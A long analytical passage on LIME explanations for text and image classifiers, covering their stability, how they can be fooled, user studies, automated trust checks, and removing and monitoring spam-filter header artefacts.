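An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the classifier does. To test this, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any review, so they knew which words were important to the classifier. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of these words on both sets of reviews. The greedy method did much worse on decision trees, because deleting a single word often did not change the prediction.

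Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that LIME behaves sensibly for some simple classifiers. If the classifier only checks whether one word is present, that word gets a weight of 1 and every other word gets 0. For a linear classifier that uses TF-IDF values, each word's weight is roughly 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. The second result assumes a very large width, but it also matched experiments at the default width well.

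These results cover classifiers that people could mostly understand without LIME. A neural network may respond to combinations of words in ways no linear model can match, even for small changes to a document. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user the result.

LIME's explanation also depends on the width. Mardaoui and Garreau found a review in which the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose it. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in artificial numerical data, where different features mattered in different regions. LIME mostly picked features that mattered overall, but when they sampled ten times closer to one input, LIME picked the features that mattered there.

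Even with fixed settings, the copies are random, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes LIME as fairly robust to this noise, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that it remains popular "despite documented instability across repeated runs". Zhang and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. For the cryptography post, LIME selected the same three words every time. For posts about atheism and Christianity, the six selected words could differ between runs, and many of those selected most often had little to do with the subject. A classifier trained on these posts may well have used such words, so their selection is not necessarily a fault in LIME.

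In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared the resulting explanations with those from the default 5,000. They used three neural networks and three collections of text. On average, the explanations differed by 16% to 18% on two collections and by 28.5% on the third, a set of film reviews. Longer documents gave less stable explanations because they need more copies. The differences became small as the number of copies grew, so using more copies is a simple remedy, though this requires more queries.

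Burger and colleagues also showed that harmless edits can change an explanation. In a description of symptoms, they replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The predicted illness stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in the explanation, where someone who read only the top few words would have missed it.

### Classifiers built to deceive LIME

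Copies with many missing words don't look like real documents, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) combines three models into one classifier. The first detects whether an input is real or was altered by an explanation method. Real inputs go to the second model, which decides by a forbidden feature, and altered inputs go to the third, which uses only harmless features.

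The researchers tested this on three datasets of numerical and categorical records. On real inputs, the combined classifier made exactly the same decisions as the model that used the forbidden feature, yet LIME ranked a harmless feature first for 91% to 100% of held-out cases. The experiments did not include text, but a message with half its words missing should also be easy to tell from a real one. A company buying a spam filter therefore cannot rely on LIME alone to check an untrusted seller's product.

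SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of features, was somewhat harder to deceive than LIME. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) proposes a defence that looks for anomalies in how a classifier responds to altered inputs, and reports that SHAP is easier to protect than LIME because its altered inputs are more realistic.

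Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reproduced the attack and tried multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. As the detector of altered inputs improved, the combination resisted deception better than either method alone. But the attacks were designed for LIME or SHAP separately, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not build one for the combination, so how well it would resist such an attack is unknown.

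### Newer versions

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants of LIME and sorts the problems they address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Fixing one problem can worsen another. For instance, using more altered copies of the input makes an explanation more stable but slower to produce.

Some variants replace the linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports lower and less variable errors than LIME in imitating classifiers of tabular data. Others avoid deleting words. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) train a model once to identify the influential words, so explaining a new sentence doesn't require altered copies of it. Its explanations agree with those of LIME and SHAP more than 92% of the time. PLEX is therefore a substitute that needs less computation, but its agreement with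 LIME is no evidence that it corrects LIME's errors.

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, tackle the broken text directly. Their method keeps some words fixed and has a language model fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. Half the copies are meant to keep the predicted class and half to change it, and 20 copies are enough for an explanation. They tested it on 150 short texts by measuring how often an explanation ranked a word that people had marked as important above one they had not:

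| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hateful and offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low scores to the nonsensical text it creates, which they say provides no signal for grammar. But an explanation with no signal would score about 0.5, so something else must have lowered LIME's score to 0.255.

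More importantly, the test measures whether explanations agree with people's reasons, which may differ from the classifier's. The researchers used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and assumed that it had done so for valid reasons. The language model's own tendency to treat certain words as important could also bring the explanations closer to human judgement. The test is therefore the wrong measure for finding shortcuts. If a classifier relied on "Posting", a faithful explanation would rank that word first and score lower for it, because no annotator would have marked "Posting" as a reason to call a post atheist.

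## Judging a whole classifier from explanations

Someone deciding whether to install a spam filter needs to know how well it will work on new mail. LIME explains one prediction at a time, but a classifier can rely on a header line for one message and on the text for the next. Judging the whole classifier therefore means reading several explanations, deciding which of the listed words are bad, and estimating how much harm they will do.

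### Choosing which predictions to show

Few people will read hundreds of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure called SP-LIME, which picks a small number B of explanations that together show as many of the important words as possible:

1. Explain every document in a collection with LIME.
2. Put the results in a matrix W with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry W_ij is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of document i, ignoring its sign.
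3. Give each word j an importance I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij), so that words used in many explanations count for more.
4. Pick the document whose explanation contains the greatest total importance.
5. Pick the document that adds the most importance from words not yet shown, and repeat until there are B documents.

Suppose that five posts have the following explanations, with all weights set to 1 for simplicity:

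| Post | Posting | Host | God | Bible | church | Keith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Post B comes first, with a total of 4.56. Posts A and C then add nothing, because B already covers all their words. Post D adds 2 and post E adds 1, so someone with time for two explanations sees B and D. Choosing two posts at random would give this pair only one time in ten.

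Finding the best possible set is impractical for large collections, but this step-by-step method always achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the maximum total. It has two weaknesses for finding artefacts. An artefact that affects few documents has low importance, so it appears late in the selection, like the name "Keith" in the example. A word also counts as shown if it appears in any chosen explanation, even with a tiny weight. The procedure is also slow, because it must explain every document before choosing any. At three seconds each, 1,000 posts take 50 minutes.

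Newer methods summarise many explanations instead of picking a few. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) scores each part of an image by its influence on the prediction, then combines the scores by kind of object, such as person, rock or water. Among models that recognise actions in photographs, one trained on less biased data gave more weight to the person and generally less to the surroundings. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, extract the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions and have several audio-language models describe them. Another language model then lists the recurring concepts. With both methods, a person still has to decide which objects or concepts the classifier should not rely on.

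### A simulated choice between two models

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with a simulated user who had to choose between two models. They added ten artificial features, each of which appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. A rule that uses only these ten features is right 68% of the time on the validation data and 50% on the test data, if the features are independent and are all more common in the same class, and the classes are equal in size.

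The researchers then trained random forests of 30 trees until they had pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. Validation accuracy therefore could not show which model in a pair was better. The simulated user looked at B explanations for each model and marked every artificial feature that appeared in them. The user then counted each model's untrustworthy predictions on the validation data, treating only the marked features as bad, and chose the model with fewer.

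Over 800 runs, LIME led the user to the better model more often than the greedy method of deleting influential words did, regardless of how the examples were picked. When the user saw only a few examples, SP-LIME did much better than LIME with randomly picked examples. The Parzen method, which had come close to LIME on some single predictions, was only slightly better than guessing.

The counting rule also works for the two invented spam filters. On mail like the training mail, removing the mailing list's header line changes 49.5% of the predictions of the first filter, which counts absent lines as evidence, but only 7.8% of the predictions of the second, which ignores them. The rule therefore selects the second filter, which is 83% accurate at the company, over the first, which is 50% accurate there. Choosing by held-out accuracy would select the first filter, which scores 98.5% to the second's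 91.9%.

However, as in the simulation with single predictions, the user recognised every bad feature on sight, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can.

### Crowd workers and graduate students

To test that, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. The workers compared the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier, one trained on the original posts and the other on the cleaned ones. They saw up to six posts, with explanations of up to six words from each classifier side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each of the four conditions had 100 workers and combined an explanation method (LIME or greedy) with a way of picking posts (random or SP-LIME's).

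In all four conditions, the workers were good at identifying the classifier trained on cleaned posts, which was the better one on web pages. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and careful picking helped a great deal with both. This is solid evidence that non-experts can spot words like "Posting" and draw the right conclusion. But all the workers judged the same pair of classifiers, and the researchers had cleaned the posts by deleting words they thought looked wrong, so the workers mostly had to agree with them about which words those were.

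In a second study, the researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, regardless of the animal.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing which parts of each image had influenced the prediction:

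| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change in the second row is large, and the explanations probably caused most of it. The cause of the change in trust is less certain because there was no control group, and being asked the same question twice may itself have made some students suspicious. The task was also easy because snow is visible and familiar, and the two mistakes pointed directly to it.

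*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a later study that had the controls missing from the earlier one. It tested how well people could predict a classifier's decisions, and also used a biased wolf and husky classifier. One group saw real explanations, another saw none, and a third saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier. The third group predicted the decisions less well than the group that saw no explanations. A bad explanation can therefore do harm, and extra attention to the images doesn't account for the benefit of a good one.

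### Odd features and unstable features

People who reject a classifier because of its explanations are making an inference. They see a feature that looks irrelevant and conclude that the classifier will fail elsewhere. Appearance and stability are separate matters, and examples from spam filtering and the newsgroups fill all four combinations:

| | Predicts the label elsewhere | Fails elsewhere |
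|---|---|---|
| Looks irrelevant | The recipient's address in encoded form, as a sign of spam | "Posting", as a sign of atheism |
| Looks relevant | "Orbit", as a sign of a post about space | "Netcom", an internet provider, as a sign of a post about cryptography |

You cannot tell from an explanation which column a feature belongs in. LIME computes the explanation from the classifier and one input, so it would be the same whether or not the feature was stable. If the mailing list's header line were as common in ham and as rare in spam at every company as in the training mail, the explanations for the two invented filters would be the same as before, and a user who distrusted the line would again choose the second filter. That filter would now be 6.6 points less accurate than the first at every company.

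To test the inference directly, researchers would ask people to rate the features of many classifiers, then measure each classifier on data from elsewhere. The crowd-worker study did this for one pair of classifiers. Nastl and Hardt's 16 prediction tasks also provide some evidence against the inference, since an expert who rejected a model for using non-causal features would usually have gained nothing.

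Still, the inference is reasonable for features such as header fields, where people know how the feature arose. Someone who knows that Usenet software adds NNTP-Posting-Host can predict that web pages will not have it. This prediction depends on knowledge of the software, and the explanation only draws attention to the word. Automated searches also depend on a judgement about which features are relevant. Ravuru and Srivastava edit inputs to test whether a classifier uses a pattern, but they start with patterns that a language model has labelled "not logically necessary" for the task.

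### Artefacts that nobody suspects

The students in the husky study could see the snow in the photographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also reveal artefacts the user has no reason to suspect. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. They called a model flawed if adding the artefact to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

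The researchers tested three kinds of explanation, but not LIME. Heat maps score each pixel by its influence on a prediction. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

The heat maps did highlight a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted it when the model ignored it too. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the ranges for four heat-map methods on images with the tag:

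| Task | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

For dogs, the two columns are almost the same, so a highlighted tag would be very little evidence of whether the model used it. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blur. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but it can only test concepts that someone thinks of, and it missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

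The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible artefacts. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
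| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who have not been warned. In their table, though, heat maps and TCAV lowered the flawed model's median rating by one point without a warning, to 3, and did not change the sound model's. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who answers "perhaps" will not stop a flawed model from going into use. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model.

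These results come from images and carry over to text only in part. Word lists from LIME show "Posting" by name, much as a photograph shows a tag. A list of words cannot express the equivalents of the blur, such as the length of a message or the absence of a header. Adebayo and colleagues also stress that users must look at inputs that contain the artefact. SP-LIME helps if the artefact is common in the collection, because the artefact will then have high importance.

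### A reply to Adebayo and colleagues

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They compared ideal heat maps with pure noise in a toy task with simple shapes. The ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965 on the measure of how well a method shows a known artefact. This criticism weakens the numerical results of Adebayo and colleagues but does not affect their user study.

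Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on an artefact. For each artefact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes, used 70 of each to train the second classifier, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. With heat maps, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one set of images and 99% to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it succeeded even with images from unrelated classes that did not contain the artefact, although the maps for those images showed nothing that a person could use.

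So explanations can contain more information about artefacts than people can see in them. But the reply does not provide a way to find an unknown artefact. The second classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as flawed or sound with respect to one artefact, and labelling models this way requires knowing what to look for. Such a classifier would be more useful if it could be trained on some artefacts and then recognise reliance on others, but these experiments did not test that.

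### User studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people without a background in explanation methods to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers gave identical answers on the images shown, so only the explanations differed. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. People who saw LIME's explanations picked correctly 36% of the time at first and 32% after rereading the material for 15 minutes. In another group, who discussed the explanations with a general-purpose chat model, the figure rose from 36% to 44%.

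Each of these percentages comes from only five people, so the changes mean little. People did no better than chance at first, which is striking because the researchers had chosen images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more sensible explanations. The crowd workers in the newsgroup study had an easier job, because it takes less thought to see that a word such as "Posting" is not about religion than to judge a highlighted patch of a photograph.

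The material around an explanation can also mislead people. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was less accurate than predicting that everyone passes (93.7% against 94.8%), although 93.7% sounds good. The 83 participants saw eight predictions. Some saw little more than each candidate's profile, while others also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. This information was all true, but it didn't show which features the model used.

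Participants who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than those who saw the least did. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the groups that saw more. Nobody fully worked out how the model decided.

The researchers deliberately left out measures of feature importance, so the study did not test LIME, which would probably have put race and gender at the top of its list. The study is a warning about dashboards that surround or replace a useful explanation with reassuring detail. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that the better people understood explanations of biased models, the less they trusted those models. People should trust a biased model less, so a rise in trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

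### Automating the judgement

Since reading explanations takes time, some researchers have tried to automate deciding which words are bad. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a program called TOWER, which uses word embeddings to measure how closely the words in a LIME explanation are related in meaning to the name of the predicted class. In one embedding, "Post" has a similarity of only 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism".

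The researchers tuned TOWER on about 1,600 models, many of them trained on deliberately damaged data. It responded clearly when they attached a different irrelevant sentence to each class, but it was less sensitive to real artefacts. When they put the headers and footers back into the newsgroup posts, the share of predictions that TOWER rated as trustworthy fell by 5 to 13 percentage points for three kinds of classifier and rose by one point for naive Bayes.

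TOWER did badly when tested against human labels for 328 predictions. People considered 293 of the predictions trustworthy, and TOWER identified only 40% of those. When it marked a prediction as untrustworthy, people agreed 14% of the time. Class names such as "positive" were a particular problem, because they are so general that few words are closely related to them.

Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, improved on this with a program, TOKI. It collects the words that influence a classifier's correct predictions on the training data and sorts them into clusters of similar meaning. If a cluster as a whole is related to the class name, all its words become keywords for the class. This lets TOKI accept "extension" as a sign of a text about computers, because its meaning is close to that of "file". TOKI classes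 a prediction as trustworthy if the words closest to the keywords contribute at least as much to it as the other words do.

Tung and colleagues compared TOKI's verdicts with about 8,000 labels based on human judgement:

| Predictions | Labelled trustworthy | TOKI agrees with the label | Untrustworthy predictions TOKI caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and film reviews | 86.9% | 93.0% | 63.8% |
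| Posts about mental health | 62.0% | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Hate speech | 90.8% | 93.3% | 66.1% |
| Software issue reports | 98.0% | 95.8% | 68.9% |
| Six other datasets | 92.2% | 92.2% | 73.7% |

A program that trusted every prediction would score the percentages in the second column, so TOKI's overall agreement is impressive only for the mental health posts. The last column is better evidence that TOKI works, because such a program would catch no untrustworthy predictions. The figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose one of TOKI's settings using the same labels.

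TOKI also guided an attack that changes a classifier's answer by replacing words. On Amazon reviews the attack succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 19% for an existing method, so TOKI's word lists contain information about what the classifiers respond to. But the labels record whether an explanation looked sensible, not whether the classifier did well on data from elsewhere, so a program that matched human judgement perfectly would still accept "netcom" as a sign of cryptography whenever people did.

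## Removing features from the data and checking a system in use

The simplest remedy for a known bad feature is to change the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label, and then retrain. But other traces of the same source may remain, and the new classifier may learn those instead.

To see how the usual methods cope with this, suppose that the mailing list in the invented spam example adds a footer to the text of every message as well as a line to the header. As before, 98% of ham and 1% of spam in the training mail came through the list, compared with 5% of each at the company. One other clue in the body is right 85% of the time everywhere. Starting from 10,000 messages, a naive Bayes filter would score as follows:

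| Change to the training data | Messages left to train on | Accuracy on mail like the training mail | Accuracy at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 98.5% | 50% |
| Strip the header line | 10,000 | 98.5% | 50% |
| Merge header line and footer into one feature | 10,000 | 98.5% | 50% |
| Balance the header line across ham and spam | 300 | 85% | 85% |
| Add copies with the header line switched | 20,000 | 98.5% | 50% |
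| Add copies with header line and footer switched | 20,000 | 85% | 85% |

### Stripping

Removing the header line does not help here because the footer carries the same information, much as posters' names do in newsgroup posts without headers. If held-out accuracy stays the same after a developer removes a very strong clue, the classifier is probably using another clue in its place.

The developer also has to know which lines to strip. The manual for the SpamAssassin filter, quoted in a mailing-list post titled *SpamAssassin* (2004), warns that header lines added by internet providers and mailing lists can let the filter take a "short cut". The filter has a setting for listing lines to ignore, but such lists are hard to complete. SpamBayes has an option to read every header line, which Peters (2003), in *1070 spam, 1 false positive*, called "dangerous" because any line can be misleading by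 accident. His correspondent had already excluded eight kinds of line, each for a good reason, but the filter had still learned to treat "2003" and "Jun" in the Date line as mild signs of spam.

The alternative is to ignore every line except those on an approved list. Tony Meyer, a SpamBayes developer, explained that the program has a list of "safe" headers and counts how often each appears in a message (quoted in Goodman, 2004, *Training empty messagesproblem*). For an early version, Peters left out every line that two colleagues thought might come from the list software or the spam collector's mail system. One of the remaining lines, X-Complaints-To, led the filter to accept 6 of the 14 ham messages it had been rejecting. Peters wondered whether the counts merely separated newsgroup traffic from other mail. They may well have, since Usenet servers commonly add X-Complaints-To and much of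 his ham had passed through Usenet. So even a cautious list can let in an artefact, and removing it makes the filter look worse on the developer's own data.

### Normalising

Normalising keeps a simplified version of a field. SpamAssassin's developers did this with DKIM signatures, which mail domains use to authenticate their messages. According to SpamAssassin's *Bug 5861*, the filter records that a signature is present but ignores its contents, which would otherwise fill the filter's word list with meaningless strings. The developer who made the change called it a good idea "as a hunch" and skipped the cross-validation he thought they should probably run. The presence of a signature can still be an artefact if, for example, all the ham is recent and all the spam is old.

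Normalising can also stop a filter from counting the same evidence many times. In the invented filter, the header line has a weight of −4.58, so three body clues with weights of 1.73 each outweigh it. If the list left ten such traces in each message, naive Bayes would add all ten weights, and it would take 27 body clues to outweigh them. Merging the traces doesn't help in the table, but only because the filter has a single body clue.

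Dickenson (2004), in *correlated clues*, tested a modified version of SpamBayes on about 21,000 legitimate messages and 4,500 spam messages. When a message came from a known mailing list, the modified filter added one feature for the list and ignored a set of words typical of it. Missed spam fell from 88 messages to 50, and messages classed as unsure fell from 309 to 262. The number of legitimate messages wrongly rejected stayed at one.

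His first attempt had made the results much worse because he had suppressed every feature common to all messages on a list, including the presence of a Subject line. Almost every email has one, but suppression removed this feature from much of his ham, so the filter began to treat it as a strong sign of spam. The corrected set of suppressed features for one list still included "html", "cross", "posts" and "encoding!", evidently from a footer asking people not to cross-post or send HTML. It also included the marker for plain text, so suppression may have removed some valid evidence along with the artefacts.

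### Changing which examples the classifier sees

The main advantage of collecting ham and spam from one source, compared with the other methods, is that it doesn't require a list of bad features. It also leaves the messages intact, but the data cover only one kind of mailbox. Artefacts can still remain, as in the single-server TREC collection, where some addresses existed only to attract spam. Arp and colleagues advise against mixing incompatible sources. Where no single source is representative, they suggest building several estimates of the real distribution and analysing each separately.

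Balancing means choosing examples so that the suspect feature is equally common in every class. Someone must first identify the feature and record which examples have it. In the invented mail, only 50 of the 5,000 spam messages have the header line and only 100 of the 5,000 ham messages lack it. With equal classes, a balanced set can contain at most 150 spam and 150 ham messages. Balancing the header line also balances the footer, because both mark the same messages. It would not balance a feature that varies independently of the header line, such as the year in the Date line if the spam is newer than the ham.

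Discarding 97% of the data also discards most of its information about the features that do generalise. The developer could duplicate the rare messages instead, but a large network may memorise them.

The last method adds an edited copy of each message, with the same label but with the header line removed if it was there and inserted if it was not. Half of the ham and half of the spam then have the line, so its weight is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. This keeps all the original messages, but the developer must know how to edit the feature without changing the correct label. That is easy for a header line and harder for words, where an edit can change the meaning. Features that the edit does not change keep their full weight, which is why the copies in the table help only when they switch the footer too. If spammers really do avoid mailing lists everywhere, the edits also remove that evidence.

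### Crowd workers as feature cleaners

All these methods except collecting data from one source need someone to identify the bad features. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to do this for a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Each worker saw ten posts, each with a LIME explanation of ten words, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The workers did not know about the web pages that the researchers would use to test the resulting classifier.

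Ten workers took part in the first round. For each worker, the researchers deleted the words that worker had chosen and retrained, which gave ten classifiers. They showed the explanations of each one to five new workers, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work from three people in succession.

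Accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to "72% or something" on average, as Ribeiro put it in Data Skeptic's interview *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*. He had reached 69% himself by using text patterns to remove headers and names. The workers therefore did slightly better than an expert working without LIME, though he was recalling the 72% figure in conversation, so it is too imprecise for a close comparison.

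Workers who saw posts chosen by SP-LIME deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 for those who saw random posts, and their classifiers did better on the web pages. Of the 200 words, 174 were each selected by at least half of the workers. Three rounds of ten posts with ten words each can show at most 300 different words, so the SP-LIME workers deleted at least two thirds of what they saw. This makes their agreement less impressive, because people who reject most words will often agree by chance.

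The experiment had no control group that deleted words at random or from a plain list of the most influential words. It therefore shows that this procedure helps, but not how much of the gain came from good judgement about individual words. The subject was also familiar, and Ribeiro doubted that LIME would be as useful for data such as genomes, where people have little intuition.

### Monitoring inputs while labels are missing

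After release, a developer can't easily measure accuracy, because correct labels arrive late or never. People who don't look in their spam folders can't report ham that ended up there. In malware detection, *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) cites the security company Kaspersky's count of 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025, or about 2,200 a day. By one estimate, an average company can label 80 samples a day. Early labels can also be wrong, so Arp and colleagues recommend waiting until the labels are stable.

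A monitor can track how often each feature appears without needing labelled messages. In the invented training mail, 49.5% of all messages have the header line, but at the company only 5% do. With 100 messages the standard error is about five percentage points, so the monitor would detect this difference almost at once. However, it would miss a change in which messages have the line if the overall frequency stayed the same. If 49.5% of ham and 49.5% of spam had the line at another company, the overall frequency would match the training mail, but the filter would be no better than chance.

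A monitor that tracks thousands of words will also report many harmless changes. Attributions, which measure how much each feature contributes to the predictions, help to rank these changes. For the invented filter, the header's average contribution to the log-odds of spam rises from −0.3 in training to +3.5 at the company. The frequency of a word with almost no weight could change just as much as the header's, but this would barely affect the predictions.

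For a linear model with fixed weights, average attributions add no information about change beyond what the frequencies already show, so they miss the second company too. But they are useful even when nothing has changed, because they show which features the classifier depends on now. A developer who sees a mailing list's header at the top of the ranking and recognises it as an artefact can ask how long it will stay useful.

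### Trial removal

Another check is to train a second classifier without the suspect feature and run it on the same incoming data, while only the live classifier's decisions take effect. The developer then counts how often the two disagree. For the original invented filter, without a footer, and a second filter that uses only the body clue, the results would be:

| | Mail like the training mail | Mail at the company |
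|---|---|---|
| Share of messages on which they disagree | 16% | 50% |
| Disagreements in which the live filter is right | 92% | 15% |

The first row requires no labels. To estimate the second, someone can label 100 of the messages on which the filters disagree. These give more information about the difference between the filters than 100 random messages would, but none about errors that both filters make. If both filters still use the footer, they will rarely disagree, and the header will wrongly appear not to matter.

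Developers of spam filters have long run such comparisons on stored mail. The SpamBayes project accepted changes to how it read messages only if tests showed an improvement, and many promising ideas had no effect or did harm. Old decisions also need retesting. In SpamAssassin's *Bug 2129*, a developer retested some earlier treatments on 39,987 ham and 23,337 spam messages because they might be out of date. One variant ignored the Message-ID line, which produces many words that occur only once.

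*Something to test* (Peters, 2002) describes a trial of an option Peters wrote that turns the absence of a header line into a feature. The trial is directly relevant to the invented filter, whose worst errors come from treating a missing line as evidence. On one tester's 11,192 ham and 1,826 spam messages, the option increased wrongly rejected ham from zero to one and missed spam from seven to eight. These differences are too small to matter, and the option stayed off by default.

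### SpamBayes's "unsure" verdict

A classifier can also decline to decide. SpamBayes originally combined its clues with Graham's formula, which gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. Its developers replaced this with a method that calculates two scores. If a message has n clues and clue i has a spam probability of p_i, they are

S = the probability that χ² is below −2 Σ ln(1 − p_i)

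H = the probability that χ² is below −2 Σ ln p_i

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with 2n degrees of freedom, the distribution that either sum would follow if the clues were independent random noise. S is high if the message contains strong signs of spam, and H is high if it contains strong signs of ham. The final score is (1 + S − H) / 2. Here are some examples with ten clues:

| Spam probabilities of the clues | S | H | Final score |
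|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Five at 0.99, five at 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Five at 0.65, five at 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| One at 0.99, nine at 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The filter labels a message "unsure" when its spam and ham scores are both high, meaning it closely resembles both kinds of mail, or both low, meaning it resembles nothing in the training data. The user can choose the cutoffs, and Popiel treated scores between 0.20 and 0.90 as unsure. SpamBayes's developers report that people usually agree that these messages are hard to classify. A typical example is the first commercial message from a company the user does business with.

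The verdict can expose a header shortcut when the header and the body give opposite evidence. But the formula assumes that clues are independent. In the last row, nine traces of one mailing list count as nine separate signs of ham, so the filter confidently accepts the message despite a strong sign of spam. Peters warned that if SpamBayes read most header lines, nearly all spam sent through mailing lists would be missed or marked as unsure. Very short messages are also a problem because they may contain few clues apart from the header.

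### Rejecting unfamiliar malware

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, developed a way to detect that a malware classifier is becoming outdated before its performance drops. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, turned it into a faster system called Transcendent. It handles each new app as follows:

1. The classifier predicts a class, such as "harmless".
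2. Transcendent calculates a nonconformity score α*, which measures how unlike earlier examples of that class the app is. For a support vector machine, this can be minus the distance from the boundary, so apps near the boundary count as the least typical.
3. It calculates p, the share of earlier examples of the class with a score of at least α*.
4. If p is below the threshold for that class, Transcendent rejects the prediction and sets the app aside for further analysis.

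If five of seven earlier examples are at least as atypical as the new app, p is 0.71 and the system normally accepts the prediction. The developers choose the thresholds using labelled training data. Barbero and colleagues looked for thresholds that gave the highest F-score on accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of apps.

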